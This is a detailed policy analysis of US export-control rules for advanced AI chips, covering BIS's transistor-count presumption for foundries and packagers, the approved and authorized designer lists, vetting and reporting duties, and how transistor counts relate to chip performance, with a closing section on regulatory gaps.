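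If the presumption is not overcome, the foundry and the packager must treat the chip as an AI chip, even if it is an ordinary one. Once the finished chip reaches the designer, what the designer may do with it depends on its actual performance.

### Four invented chips

In the following examples, the shipments take place in December 2026, and any designer that is neither approved nor authorized is based somewhere the November 2026 rule did not affect, so the foundry and packager routes remain available.

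#### A phone processor

The designer is a Taiwanese company that has not agreed to the reporting, so it is not authorized. The die measures 110 square millimeters and the process fits 200 million transistors into each square millimeter, so the area method gives a count of 22 billion. The foundry packages the chip in Taiwan and attests that the count is below 30 billion, which overcomes the presumption. The foundry does not have to open the layout file or ask how fast the chip is.

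If the designer were approved, it could send the chip's performance figures instead, and nobody would need to count transistors. A phone chip whose AI unit performs 40 trillion operations per second at 8 bits has a TPP of 320 from that unit, a fifth of the lowest threshold in 3A090.a.

But if the designer remained unauthorized and hired a packager not on the approved list, the presumption would stand. The foundry would have to treat a phone chip as a data-center AI chip, even though none of the chip's figures gave cause for concern.

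#### A networking chip with 45 billion transistors

This chip directs traffic between servers. It has no HBM and does very little of the arithmetic that TPP measures, so it is far below the performance thresholds.

If the designer is neither approved nor authorized, the presumption stands because the chip's 45 billion transistors exceed the limit. They also exceed the higher limits for 2027 and 2029. The designer's best course is to become authorized, if it qualifies, or to seek approval. Otherwise the foundry needs a license wherever a 3A090.a chip would need one.

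Before concluding that the chip is over the limit, the foundry should check whether the 45 billion figure was calculated by multiplying area by density. If so, a count from the layout might give 33 billion. That would still be over the limit in December 2026 but under it in January 2027.

An approved designer would not have this problem. Broadcom, Cisco and Marvell all design networking chips and were on BIS's original list of approved designers. Any of them could provide a datasheet showing a very low TPP, and the foundry could ship the same chip without counting its transistors. The chip's marketing for data centers would not matter, because the chip is too slow for 3A090.a.

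#### A 28-billion-transistor die, shipped unpackaged

The transistor limit applies to the finished package. The 28-billion-transistor die seems to pass on its own, but two of them in one package would have 56 billion transistors. The foundry is not doing the packaging, so it cannot attest to the package's count, and the same would be true even for a die with 1 billion transistors.

If the designer is not approved or authorized, the only remaining way to overcome the presumption is for an approved packager to attest that the finished package will have fewer than 30 billion transistors. A package containing one of these dies and no other advanced logic would meet that limit. The presumption stands if the wafers are going to a packager that is not on the list, or to a designer who will not say who is packaging them.

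Even an approved packager has no finished package to examine when it makes its attestation, because the foundry needs the attestation before it ships the wafers. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that the packager could attest only to the planned design, and would need technical details from the foundry to do even that. It asked BIS to drop the attestation requirement for foundry shipments to approved packagers.

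That would make the foundry's work easier, but the foundry would have no statement about how many dies would go into the package. An attestation based on a plan is weaker than one based on a finished chip, but it does commit a vetted company to a particular number, which the packager can check before shipping the chips.

Foundries often put prototype designs from several customers on one wafer to share the cost, and ship a few hundred dies of each design, usually unpackaged. The association also proposed that BIS either exempt these wafers or accept the foundry's own attestation that each die has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The proposal seems reasonable because the risk is much smaller when a few hundred dies could supply only a small part of an AI data center. But under Note 1 as BIS wrote it in January 2025, prototypes face the same presumption as a production run.

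#### A data-center accelerator from an approved designer

This chip has 100 billion transistors, HBM and a TPP of 16,000. Its designer is approved and sends an accurate datasheet, which shows that the chip is well over the 3A090.a threshold. The datasheet therefore cannot overcome the presumption, and the chip also fails the transistor test, so the foundry must treat it as a 3A090.a chip.

The designer's approval still matters for License Exception ACM, which allows companies to ship AI chips without an individual license for development, production or storage. The recipient must be a private company outside Macau and the D:5 countries, with no headquarters or ultimate parent there. In the January 2025 rule, BIS limited the exception for 3A090.a chips to those from approved or authorized designers. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule left the exception in place.

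So where a license is required, a foundry may be able to use the exception to send the accelerator to an eligible packager, but it could not send the unlisted designer's networking chip this way, because it only presumes that chip to be an AI chip.

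## Why regulators count transistors and how well the count tracks AI performance

3A090.a controls chips by speed, which the transistor test does not measure. BIS chose the test because foundries and packagers can check a transistor count themselves but mostly have to rely on customers for performance figures. Some AI chips have few enough transistors to pass the test, and some chips that are useless for AI have too many.

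### What a foundry can verify

In the January 2025 rule, BIS wrote that a foundry would struggle to detect a customer's lies about a chip's performance even if it packaged and tested the chip itself, because contractual and technical obstacles make the design file hard to analyze. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, which a former TSMC lawyer co-wrote, also says that foundries found false performance claims very hard to catch.

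The design file is a poor guide to speed because it describes shapes. To calculate TPP from it, an engineer has to work out which shapes form transistors, which transistors form multipliers, and how many bits each multiplier handles. The engineer also needs the clock speed, which isn't in the file because it depends partly on the finished product's voltage and cooling.

A chip's TPP depends on its clock speed as well as its layout. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, has 108 working copies of the same processing block, each of which can do 1,024 multiply-accumulate steps on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle. At the chip's top speed of 1.41 gigahertz, that gives a TPP of about 4,990. At 1 gigahertz, the same layout would have a TPP of about 3,500.

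BIS therefore wanted "verifiable technical metrics" and chose the process node, which the foundry knows, and the transistor count, which the foundry and the packager can confirm together. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that companies that only test chips cannot confirm the count, unlike those that assemble the package.

Transistor counts have another advantage, which BIS did not mention. The count stays the same however many of a die's repeated blocks the designer plans to use, while a performance figure changes. Designers often switch off part of a die so that they can still sell dies with small defects. According to Nvidia (2020), the full A100 die has 128 of these blocks, but the product uses only 108. With all 128 working at the same clock speed, the TPP would be about 5,900.

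### How accurate the estimate is

The area method can overestimate a chip's transistor count. It gives 74 billion for the A100 if we assume 90 million transistors per square millimeter, the figure for TSMC's first 7-nanometer process. That is more than a third above the true count of 54.2 billion.

For a die near the limit, the counting method can decide whether it passes. An area-based estimate that assumes 90 million transistors per square millimeter puts a die at 30 billion transistors when its area is 333 square millimeters. A die with the A100's density actually reaches 30 billion only at 457 square millimeters. If its area is between those sizes, it fails under the area-based estimate even though a count from the layout would show that it is below the limit.

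The contracts that worried BIS could bar a foundry from counting the transistors in a chip's layout. But a designer whose die is in this range has a good reason to let the foundry inspect the layout.

Density varies even between designs on the same process. Lynskey, in *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, gives 98.3 million transistors per square millimeter for the die in Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, and 125.5 million for the AD102 graphics die. He attributes the difference to the space the H100 die devotes to high-precision arithmetic, its full-speed AI units and its connections to HBM.

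Cache, the fast memory on the die, by contrast raises transistor density. A standard cache cell uses six transistors to store one bit, so each megabyte takes about 50 million transistors, and designers pack these cells very tightly. AMD makes an add-on cache die on TSMC's 7-nanometer process with 4.7 billion transistors on about 41 square millimeters, or 115 million per square millimeter. That is well above the 90 million usually quoted for the process, a figure based on a typical mix of logic circuits.

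BIS treats die area times transistor density as an upper limit on the transistor count, which is correct for most designs. But a die that is mostly cache could have more transistors than this estimate if the foundry uses the usual density for logic. A careful foundry would use a higher density for such a die.

Some transistors contribute nothing to performance. Dummy transistors can raise a layout count, as can the A100's 20 unused blocks.

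### Performance per transistor

Even a perfect count would be only a rough guide to TPP. To see how rough, divide each chip's TPP by its transistor count.

Nvidia's datasheet for the A100 lists 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits. Both rates give a TPP of 4,992. The datasheet also lists rates twice as high, but BIS does not count those because they rely on skipping zeros.

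*NVIDIA H100 Specs*, a guide from the cloud computing company Spheron, lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits with zero-skipping. Halving that to remove the effect of zero-skipping, then multiplying by 8 for the bit length, gives a TPP of 15,832. Nvidia says the design has "over 80 billion" transistors.

The table adds the V100, which came before the A100, and two newer chips, Nvidia's B200 and AMD's MI455X. Wccftech, a hardware news site, lists 21.1 billion transistors for the V100 and 208 billion for the B200. SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer* gives 320 billion for the MI455X, a 2026 accelerator with 12 logic dies. The TPP figures for the two newer chips come from their makers' advertised speeds, which are 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits for the B200 and 40,000 trillion at 4 bits for the MI455X. The MI455X figure assumes that AMD's advertised speed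 does not depend on skipping zeros.

| Chip | Transistors (billions) | TPP | TPP per billion transistors | TPP of a 30-billion-transistor chip at that ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 21.1 | 2,000 | 95 | 2,800 |
| A100 | 54.2 | 4,992 | 92 | 2,800 |
| H100 | 80 | 15,832 | 198 | 5,900 |
| B200 | 208 | 36,000 | 173 | 5,200 |
| MI455X | 320 | 160,000 | 500 | 15,000 |

The last column is only an illustration. It assumes that a designer could shrink every part of the chip in proportion. A real small chip might do worse, because some parts, such as the links to other chips, do not shrink much. It might also do better if the designer left out features that AI doesn't need.

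With that caveat, a data-center chip just under the 30-billion limit would fall under 3A090.a at either the A100's ratio or the H100's. At the H100's ratio, its TPP would be 5,900, above the 4,800 threshold. At the A100's ratio, its TPP would be only 2,800, but it would have the A100's performance density of 6.04, just above the density threshold of 5.92. Slowing this second chip's clock by 3% would move it into the weaker 3A090.b tier.

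The V100 has almost the same TPP per transistor as the A100, but its older process needs much more silicon for the same number of transistors. A 30-billion-transistor version would cover nearly 1,160 square millimeters and have a performance density of only about 2.5, which would put it in 3A090.b. Two chips with the same transistor count and nearly the same TPP can therefore fall into different tiers.

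The ratio of performance to transistor count has also risen unevenly. It barely changed from the V100 to the A100, more than doubled with the H100, and then fell slightly with the B200. The H100 has only about 48% more transistors than the A100, but Gwennap's *Nvidia Hopper Leaps Ahead* described it as tripling the A100's raw performance.

The Semiconductor Industry Association has proposed exempting chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. At the H100's ratios, a chip just under that limit would have a TPP of almost 2,000 and a performance density of 19. It would meet the 3A090.a thresholds, so the exemption could let some controlled chips through. The association may still be right that nobody is likely to train AI models on such chips, since it would take eight of them to match one H100.

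### AI chips below the limit

BIS considered a package below the limit "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. That may be true of graphics processors such as Nvidia's, but at least two advanced AI chips from other companies fall below the limit.

Google's engineers have reported that the TPU v4 has 22 billion transistors, a die smaller than 600 square millimeters and a peak speed of 275 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Its TPP is therefore 4,400 and its performance density is at least 7.3, which puts it in 3A090.a. Google trained PaLM, a leading language model of 2022, on more than 6,000 of these chips.

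The first AI chip designed by Groq, an American company, has 26.8 billion transistors, is made on a 14-nanometer process, and uses no HBM. It runs at up to 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives it a TPP of 6,000.

A chip with either set of figures could pass the transistor test if an unlisted designer ordered it. For the TPU v4, the result might depend on how the foundry counted. The cruder area method, at 90 million transistors per square millimeter, could give as much as 54 billion transistors, which would fail, while a count from the layout gives 22 billion, which would pass.

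Both chips date from around 2020, yet they have about the same TPP per transistor as the H100 or slightly more, probably because they are more specialized. An A100 also has to handle 64-bit scientific computing and many other kinds of programs, and the circuits for that use up transistors. A designer who only wants AI performance can leave out most of those circuits. BIS's limit is therefore weakest against the chips built most narrowly for AI.

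This weakness is real but limited. The leading accelerators have far more than 30 billion transistors, so the threshold will catch them if the count is reported honestly. A buyer trying to match one B200 with chips like the TPU v4 would need about eight, plus the extra power and networking to make them work together. A foundry that knows the chip's real speed still has to treat it as controlled, so the misses matter most when the foundry has only the customer's account to rely on.

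### Large chips with little AI performance

The opposite error, a high transistor count on a chip with low TPP, is easier to find. Nvidia's Quantum-2, a 7-nanometer chip that directs data between servers, has 57 billion transistors, more than the A100. It uses them to move data, and most of its arithmetic is adding up numbers as they pass through. It does very little of the multiplying that TPP measures.

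Apple's M1 Ultra, a desktop processor, has 114 billion transistors. Apple rates its graphics unit at 21 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of 672 at 32 bits. The chip's AI unit performs another 22 trillion, which adds a TPP of 352 if those are 16-bit operations. The total is about 1,000, well below the lowest 3A090.a threshold. That is roughly 9 TPP per billion transistors, a tenth of the A100's ratio.

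Semiconductor Engineering's *How To Compare Chips* says transistor density matters only if the chip can use the transistors. AI performance depends on how many of them multiply numbers. The M1 Ultra also uses some of its transistors to run ordinary software, draw graphics and process video.

Apple and Nvidia are approved designers, so the transistor count need not delay their chips, though it may delay those of other designers. CSIS warned that a foundry could be refused permission to ship a chip that performs below the control threshold, only because no acceptable party would vouch for it.

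Transistor counts can also mislead because a foundry cannot tell from a die which product it will go into. Nvidia uses the AD104 die, with 35.8 billion transistors, in both the L4, a data-center card, and the RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card. The L4 has a TPP of about 1,940 and a performance density of about 6.6, so 3A090.a covers it. The gaming card is somewhat faster but exempt, because its TPP is below 4,800 and Nvidia does not sell it for data centers.

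### What the HBM condition adds

TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate but not how fast it can read data from memory, which is just as important for many AI tasks. To produce each word or part of a word, a chip running a language model typically has to read most of the model's stored values from memory. The original A100 has 40 gigabytes of HBM and can read 1,555 gigabytes per second, so it can read its entire memory about 39 times a second. The L4 has only 24 gigabytes of ordinary graphics memory and can read all of it about 12 times a second.

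HBM is also expensive, and few products need that much bandwidth, so a large logic chip with HBM beside it is probably for AI or scientific computing. A transistor count cannot provide this evidence of a chip's purpose.

BIS makes little use of it, however. The HBM condition has no effect until 2027, when the limit for packages without HBM first rises. BIS presumably included the increase to allow for ordinary chips, which gain transistors with each generation. Apple's M4, a processor for tablets and laptops, already has 28 billion transistors.

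The higher limits will also let through some AI chips that do not use HBM. A chip like the L4 fails the test in 2026 and 2027 but would pass in 2029 if the foundry counted transistors from the layout. Groq's chip, which keeps its data in 230 megabytes of memory on the die, already passes.

HBM can also be a misleading sign of an AI chip. Broadcom has used it in some networking chips to hold data waiting to be sent. If such a chip had 38 billion transistors, it would fail the test in 2029 because of its HBM, while the L4, which is an AI chip, would pass.

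### Why the limit loosens over time

A fixed transistor limit caps a chip's performance only as long as performance per transistor stays the same. At the A100's ratio of TPP to transistors, a package with just under 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 2,800. At the MI455X's ratio, it would have a TPP of about 15,000, which is more than five times as high and nearly equal to an H100's.

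Raising the limit adds to this effect. A package without HBM that stays just under 40 billion transistors in 2029 could have a TPP of 7,900 at the H100's ratio of TPP to transistors, and 20,000 at the MI455X's. Those figures are high for chips without HBM, and slow memory would keep many such chips from reaching their full speed. But 3A090.a does not depend on memory speed, so it would still cover them if they were for data centers.

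To hold the performance cap steady, BIS would have to lower the transistor limit as chips improve. Keeping the cap at the 5,900 TPP that the H100's ratio allows would mean a limit of about 12 billion transistors at the MI455X's ratio, less than half the number in Apple's tablet chip. AI chips need fewer and fewer transistors to reach a given speed while ordinary chips keep adding them, so no single limit can separate the two for long.

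BIS could instead review the limit regularly against new chips, or set a different limit for each node. Separate limits would help account for differences like the one between the V100 and the H100. They would not have covered Google's or Groq's chip unless BIS had set them low enough to stop many ordinary chips made on the same processes.

### Other checks a foundry could make

Foundries and packagers could look at several other features, though each has its own blind spots.

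| Check | What it requires | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Die area | Measuring the die | How advanced the process is and what the circuits do |
| Memory interfaces | Examining the die or its layout for HBM connections | AI chips that use ordinary memory or memory on the die |
| Repeated arithmetic blocks | The layout or detailed images, and engineers who can interpret them | The clock speed and how many blocks the designer will use |
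| Full design-file review | The customer's permission and a lot of expert time | The clock speed, the other dies in the package and the intended market |
| Testing after packaging | A finished chip and software to run it | Any speed the chip does not show during the test |

Die area is the easiest metric to measure but the least informative. The V100 and H100 have nearly the same die area (815 and 814 square millimeters), yet the H100 has eight times the TPP. The H100 also has almost four times as many transistors, so the transistor count reflects at least part of the difference in TPP, which is a good argument for using it instead of die area.

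A foundry could check a die's memory interfaces to see whether the chip is designed to use HBM, which it often cannot learn from the order. HBM needs an unusually wide connection, which in the A100 carries 5,120 bits at a time, and the circuits for it take up a visible part of the die. The foundry would not have to ask who was packaging the chip. But the check would find nothing if the HBM connections were on a separate die from another foundry.

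Arithmetic blocks are closest to what 3A090.a measures. AI chips contain large numbers of identical multipliers, usually in regular grids. An engineer who found the A100's 128 blocks and worked out that each could do 1,024 multiply-adds per clock cycle could tell that the chip was fast without knowing its exact clock speed. With every block working, the TPP would be about 4,200 at 1 gigahertz and 8,400 at 2 gigahertz. A networking chip such as Quantum-2 has few such multipliers to count.

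The drawback is that the engineer has to interpret the layout, which BIS thought contracts might forbid and foundries might find difficult. A foundry could limit this work by starting with the transistor count and looking for multipliers only in chips that the count leaves in doubt. That would probably clear many large networking chips and, if the foundry also looked at dies somewhat below the limit, catch some specialized AI chips. Under Note 1, however, foundries get no credit for such a check.

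Performance testing is harder for a foundry or packager than for an exporter of finished chips. Under its January 2026 policy for sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires exporters to certify that an independent company has tested the chips in the United States to verify their performance. Those chips have published specifications and working software. A foundry shipping wafers has nothing comparable to test, and a packager usually depends on the customer's own test program.

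Tests can also show that a chip is above the threshold more reliably than they can show that it is below. A chip that reaches a TPP of 5,000 in a test is certainly above the threshold. But TPP is a theoretical peak that real programs seldom reach, so a chip that reaches only 1,000 may be slow, or the software may have used only part of it.

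## Approved and authorized designers and packagers

Two of the three ways to overcome the presumption depend on who supplies the evidence. A foundry can accept performance figures from a designer that the US government considers trustworthy, or a transistor count from a packager that the government has vetted.

The same datasheet can be enough to clear one company's chip but not another's. BIS justified this in the January 2025 rule by noting that some designers and packagers "have a long history of compliance with export controls". Approved companies are named on a published list, while authorized designers are unlisted and qualify mainly by where they are based.

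### The first lists

BIS published both lists in the January 2025 rule, naming 33 designers and 24 packagers. The designers include chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, and technology companies that design AI chips for their own data centers, such as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The designer list also includes the defense contractors Boeing, Raytheon and L3Harris, as well as Tesla, which designs chips for its cars, and Block, a payments company that designs chips for mining bitcoin.

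Only seven of the 33 designers are headquartered outside the United States: Infineon, MediaTek, Mitsubishi, Nokia, NXP, Realtek and Sony. None of the 33 is South Korean. Samsung designs its own phone processors but is only on the packager list. Groq, whose first AI chip has few enough transistors to pass the transistor test, is also missing from the designer list.

The packager list is more international. It includes Taiwan's ASE, the largest independent packager, as well as HT Micron of Brazil and KESM of Malaysia. China's JCET and Tongfu are among the world's largest packagers, but they are ineligible because BIS does not accept companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China. That also rules out STATS ChipPAC, a packager in Singapore that JCET owns.

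A few of the listed packagers, including KESM and Taiwan's Ardentec, mainly test chips. Their listing has little effect, because Note 1 accepts a transistor count only from an approved company that packages the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to stop considering companies that only do testing.

BIS did not wait for applications before drawing up the first lists. It looked for packagers that already handled covered advanced logic chips and had headquarters outside Macau and the D:5 countries, then vetted each one using public and government information. For the first lists, the agencies involved considered:

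- the company's record of appropriate end uses and compliance with US export controls
- any damaging information, such as doubts about who owns it
- whether it had bought advanced chips for a long time, and the volume and nature of its chip trade
- its ability to prevent misuse and diversion of computing resources
- where it has its headquarters and main operations

BIS did not explain how it weighed these factors or why it chose any particular company.

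There is little sign that either list has changed since. The April 2026 rule that extended authorized status did not change them. The November 2026 rule amended the part of the regulations that contains the lists, but the amendment may have concerned only the license exceptions in the same part, some of which BIS was removing. Neither BIS's summary of the November rule nor Morrison Foerster's overview mentions a company joining or leaving a list.

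### How a company gets approved

A company that wants to join a list emails BIS a request for an advisory opinion. The company must describe its ownership, subsidiaries, joint ventures and any ties to governments or militaries, and give the address of every site. It must also list the covered chips it expects to design or handle, with their performance and intended uses, and agree to let US officials inspect its premises.

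The End-User Review Committee then decides on the application. Its members are officials from several US agencies, including the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, and it also decides which companies go on the Entity List. It considers much the same factors as for the first lists, along with the applicant's relationships with other companies and its home country's export controls. It may want to inspect the applicant's premises before deciding.

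BIS excludes Chinese companies on the grounds that they could face "significant pressure to provide inaccurate information" to foundries in order to get restricted chips made. The exclusion is absolute, so even a Chinese designer of smartwatch chips with a perfect compliance record cannot apply.

It is less clear who else can apply. In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that a designer must plan to produce at least one 3A090.a chip, which would exclude most designers of phone and networking chips. The regulation itself requires only that the company has designed, assembled, tested or packaged chips, or has credible plans to do so. The regulation should prevail, and its broader test makes more sense, since a designer whose chips are all slow has the most to gain from having its datasheets believed.

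Rejection does not create any new license requirement, and the company can apply again. Approved companies must promptly report material changes, such as a new owner, and BIS can suspend or revoke their approval. Any agency on the committee can propose removing a company.

### Authorized designers

Until at least the end of 2026, a company can be an authorized designer without a decision from BIS if it meets the three conditions in Note 1: it is headquartered in Taiwan or a Group A:1 or A:5 country, neither it nor its ultimate parent is based in Macau or a D:5 country, and it consents to reporting.

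South Korean, Japanese and most European designers can meet the headquarters condition. Singapore and Israel are in neither group, so designers from those countries cannot meet it, but they can still apply for approval.

BIS said it trusted designers from the eligible places because their governments take part in international export control arrangements, can control the relevant goods themselves or have other incentives to make the system work. It also considered companies there less likely to lie to a foundry about a chip. It added that these places account for the "vast majority" of foundries' revenue, so most business could continue without a license.

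The second reason is about companies on average. A newly registered company in Tokyo can meet all three conditions as easily as Samsung can. So can a company with a Chinese minority shareholder, or one whose Chinese owner holds it in someone else's name. BIS relies on the foundry to notice problems with a particular customer.

### The vetting form and the quarterly report

The foundry must include in its reports to BIS a completed vetting form for each authorized designer. The form has 21 yes-or-no questions, worded so that "yes" is always the worrying answer.

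| Part of the form | Questions | Examples of a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the company is genuine | 7 | It has no website, or its phone number has another country's code |
| Matches with US restricted-party lists | 3 | Its senior managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a listed company |
| Related companies and other parties | 3 | A parent, subsidiary or beneficial owner has headquarters in China |
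| General red flags | 8 | The order is too large for the company, or it is paying more than the market price |

A "yes" does not disqualify the designer, but the foundry must record how it resolved the concern. For example, a Japanese designer with a subsidiary in Shanghai would get a "yes" in the third part. The foundry could explain that the subsidiary only provides customer support. If the foundry can't resolve the concern, it has a red flag and must investigate further before going ahead.

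Much of the form would catch only a careless front company, since anyone can set up a website and a matching email address. The questions about shared managers and unusually large orders are harder to evade. No question on the form covers the chip's design, so a foundry can use the answers to help decide whether to believe a datasheet, but not to prove that the datasheet is wrong. BIS described the questions as good practice rather than a complete check.

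The foundry files its report every quarter. Besides the form, it must give the designer's name, address and contact person, and the name, model number and quantity of the chips it sold. BIS made foundries responsible for reporting because only a few companies can make such advanced chips, while many more design or package them. Foundries do not have to report on approved designers, although BIS said it could require reporting on them if they caused concern.

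The regulation is unclear about which chips the foundry must report. The reporting requirement covers chips that are "specified" or "presumed to be specified" under 3A090.a. If an authorized designer provides a datasheet stating that its chip is too slow for 3A090.a, the presumption no longer applies, so on a literal reading the foundry would not have to report the chip. The report would then omit the chips for which a false datasheet matters most.

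BIS probably meant to require reports on authorized designers' chips even when the presumption is overcome. The title of the reporting section refers to covered advanced logic chips in general, and BIS wrote that authorized designers could overcome the presumption "if their 'front-end fabricators' comply with reporting requirements". That condition would make little sense if overcoming the presumption removed the need to report. A cautious foundry would report these chips too, but BIS could settle the question by changing a few words.

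Even a complete report can arrive months after the chips ship. A foundry that ships chips on February 1 does not have to report them until the end of May, and a dishonest customer could have moved them several times by then. The reports are therefore more useful for spotting a suspicious customer before its next order than for stopping the first order.

### The deadline for authorized status

BIS expected approval to become the main way for designers to avoid the presumption, and the January 2025 rule limited how long they could stay authorized without it. Any designer that met the three conditions could be authorized until April 13, 2026. After that, it would also need to have applied for approval, and its authorized status would end 180 days after it applied.

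The Bureau of Industry and Security extended the deadline from April 13 to December 31, 2026, through a rule that took effect on April 7 and was published on April 9. The agency said the extension would give companies more time to apply and give it more time to process the applications. It estimated that the extension would bring in 75 more requests for advisory opinions and add 20 approved designers, increasing the original list from 33 to 53.

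BIS also estimated that the 75 requests would take 38 hours in total to prepare, or about half an hour each. That is hard to believe for an application that has to describe a company's ownership, sites and future chips. The figure is close to the 29.4 minutes it assumes for its general application form, so it may not be based on how long these applications take.

Kevin Wolf, a lawyer who used to run export administration at BIS, said the extension kept things as they were for designers in allied countries, who no longer had to worry that their status would expire after 180 days. S&P Global (2026) reported that others saw the extension as a tacit admission that BIS had fallen behind. The two views are compatible, and BIS's wish for more processing time supports the second. At a congressional hearing that month, the head of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, backed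 a proposed $215 million increase in BIS's budget.

Some designers may also have seen little reason to hurry. In May 2025, BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. According to a letter from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, this made it unclear whether foundries still had to follow the Foundry Due Diligence Rule for designers outside China that BIS had not approved.

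The extension weakens security. Companies had to start complying on January 31, 2025, so an eligible designer can have its datasheets accepted for 23 months, until the end of 2026, without the US government ever vetting the designer.

The 180-day limit could also penalize designers who apply early. Note 1 counts the days from when the designer submits its application:

- A designer that applies on December 31, 2026, stays authorized until June 29, 2027.
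- A designer that applied on June 1, 2026, reached its 180th day on November 28. If BIS has still not decided by the end of the year, the designer loses its authorized status as soon as the new conditions take effect.

BIS is unlikely to have wanted to reward companies for waiting. Its summary of dates in the April rule suggests a different reading, in which applications must arrive by December 31 and applicants then have 180 days. That reading would treat early and late applicants alike, but it would seem to exclude a designer founded in 2027, even though Note 1 allows such a designer to apply and become authorized. Under either reading, it is unclear whether a company can get another 180 days by applying again.

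The November 2026 rule appears to have kept the December 31 date, since neither BIS's summary nor Morrison Foerster's overview mentions a change. But the rule made approval more valuable for designers in countries where the foundry and packager routes are no longer available. A Singaporean designer cannot become authorized, so it now seems to need either approval or a license.

Approved packagers, by contrast, can no longer use their attestations to clear chips for those designers, so their approval is worth less than it was. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in South Korea's Electronic Times, described this as a sharp cut to a "fast track" for orders from third countries and raised concerns about the effect on Samsung's foundry business and Korean packagers.

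### Whether approval covers subsidiaries

The lists give company names without addresses, and BIS did not specify whether approving a company also approves its subsidiaries. The names on the lists are conflicting evidence on this question.

Alphabet is on the designer list, but its subsidiary Google designs the AI chips. ASE Technology Holding is on the packager list, but its subsidiaries run the packaging plants. If approval covered only the named company, these two entries would be almost useless, so BIS presumably meant to include at least some subsidiaries.

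However, BAE Systems, Inc. is the American subsidiary of a British company, which suggests that BIS sometimes deliberately chose one part of a group. The Entity List does not support automatic coverage of subsidiaries either, because BIS has suspended the rule that would extend that list's restrictions to certain affiliates. Even a clear rule on subsidiaries would not explain the entry for "Mitsubishi Group", because Mitsubishi is a loose family of independent companies without a common parent, and the entry does not show which of them BIS approved.

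The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to make approval cover all subsidiaries. It argued that an American parent is already responsible for the compliance of its wholly owned foreign subsidiaries, and that if BIS excluded them, foreign packagers would take their business without any benefit to national security. If BIS would not go that far, the association asked it to accept the parent's attestation for chips packaged at a plant in a D:5 country.

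This is reasonable for a subsidiary in Japan or Malaysia, but harder to accept for a plant in China, such as the one the American packager Amkor runs in Shanghai. BIS excludes Chinese companies because they may be pressured to give false information, and local managers of an American-owned plant could face similar pressure. Head office could then sign a false attestation in good faith if it relied on what the plant told it.

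BIS could remove most of the uncertainty by naming the subsidiaries and plants that each approval covers, and applicants already have to give it the addresses of all their sites. BIS did not address the question in the April 2026 rule, so a foundry dealing with a subsidiary has to interpret the list itself or ask BIS.

### Newcomers and self-reported figures

The lists favor established companies. BIS vetted the first 33 designers without making them apply, and one of its factors was a long history of buying advanced chips, which a start-up cannot have. A company with only "credible plans" to design chips can still apply, and authorized status lets an eligible designer order chips in the meantime. Cerebras, which was founded in 2015 and designs wafer-sized AI processors, was on the first list.

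The allowance may not be enough if BIS is slow. Note 1 ends a designer's authorized status after 180 days, even if BIS caused the delay. A start-up with a small chip could then use the transistor test, if that route is open to it, but one with a 45-billion-transistor networking chip could not, while its larger competitors could keep sending datasheets. BIS could fix this by letting authorized status continue until BIS decides on the application, although a doubtful company would then also keep its status during any backlog.

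The more serious objection is that the designer route relies on the kind of evidence BIS had decided foundries could not trust. BIS vets the company, but nobody has to check the figures for each new chip. BIS responds that companies with a strong compliance record are "likely to be trustworthy", and that it can inspect approved companies and revoke their approval.

A good record does not guarantee compliance. Seagate was a long-established American company when it shipped Huawei the hard drives that led to its penalty. But large designers have strong reasons not to lie about a chip's speed. By lying, Nvidia would risk losing easy access to TSMC, on which almost its entire business depends. It also sells its chips openly, so customers and reviewers can measure them and would soon notice if a datasheet understated a chip's performance by half.

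Those safeguards are much weaker for a small authorized designer that makes one chip for one private customer. Such a designer has less to lose, outsiders may never see the chip, and BIS may not have vetted the company before its first order. BIS could reduce the risk with little burden on other designers by requiring an independent test of a new authorized designer's first finished chips before the foundry ships more. The test would catch a chip that clearly outperformed its datasheet.

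## How the criteria can be evaded

A customer who wants a restricted chip can try to keep its transistor count low, get someone to vouch for false figures, or hide who is placing the order. The customer can also avoid the rule without deceiving anyone, by using large numbers of weaker chips or ordering from a Chinese foundry.

The dies that reached Huawei from TSMC are the only large diversion of foundry-made AI chips that is well documented in public sources, and TSMC made them before the rule existed. Most of the other concerns about these methods come from officials, legislators and researchers describing what could happen.

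### Low counts and divided processors

A per-die transistor limit would be easy to evade because designers already split large processors into several dies for ordinary engineering reasons. The 12 logic dies in AMD's MI455X average just under 27 billion transistors each, below BIS's 30-billion limit, but the package's total is more than ten times the limit. A foundry that saw only one of these dies would have little reason for concern.

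Splitting a processor into several dies doesn't help a customer evade the rule, provided that someone reliable counts the dies when they are packaged, because BIS counts every covered die in the finished package. A foundry that does its own packaging can see what goes into the package. If an approved packager does it, the foundry has to rely on the packager's plan for the package, which the customer could change afterward. But the packager has to apply the presumption again when it ships the finished chips, so the evasion would work only if the packager missed the change or lied about it.

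Comparing the number of dies a foundry supplied with the number of packages made from them could catch some of these cases, because a packager that puts two dies in each package ships about half as many packages as one that uses a single die. The foundry knows how many dies it supplied, but BIS does not require packagers to report how many packages they made from them, so nobody routinely makes this comparison.

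A single die just under the transistor limit can have an accurate count and still be fast enough to fall under 3A090.a, as Google's TPU v4 is. A foundry cannot treat a count close to the limit as suspicious in itself, since ordinary chips such as Apple's M4 have similar counts.

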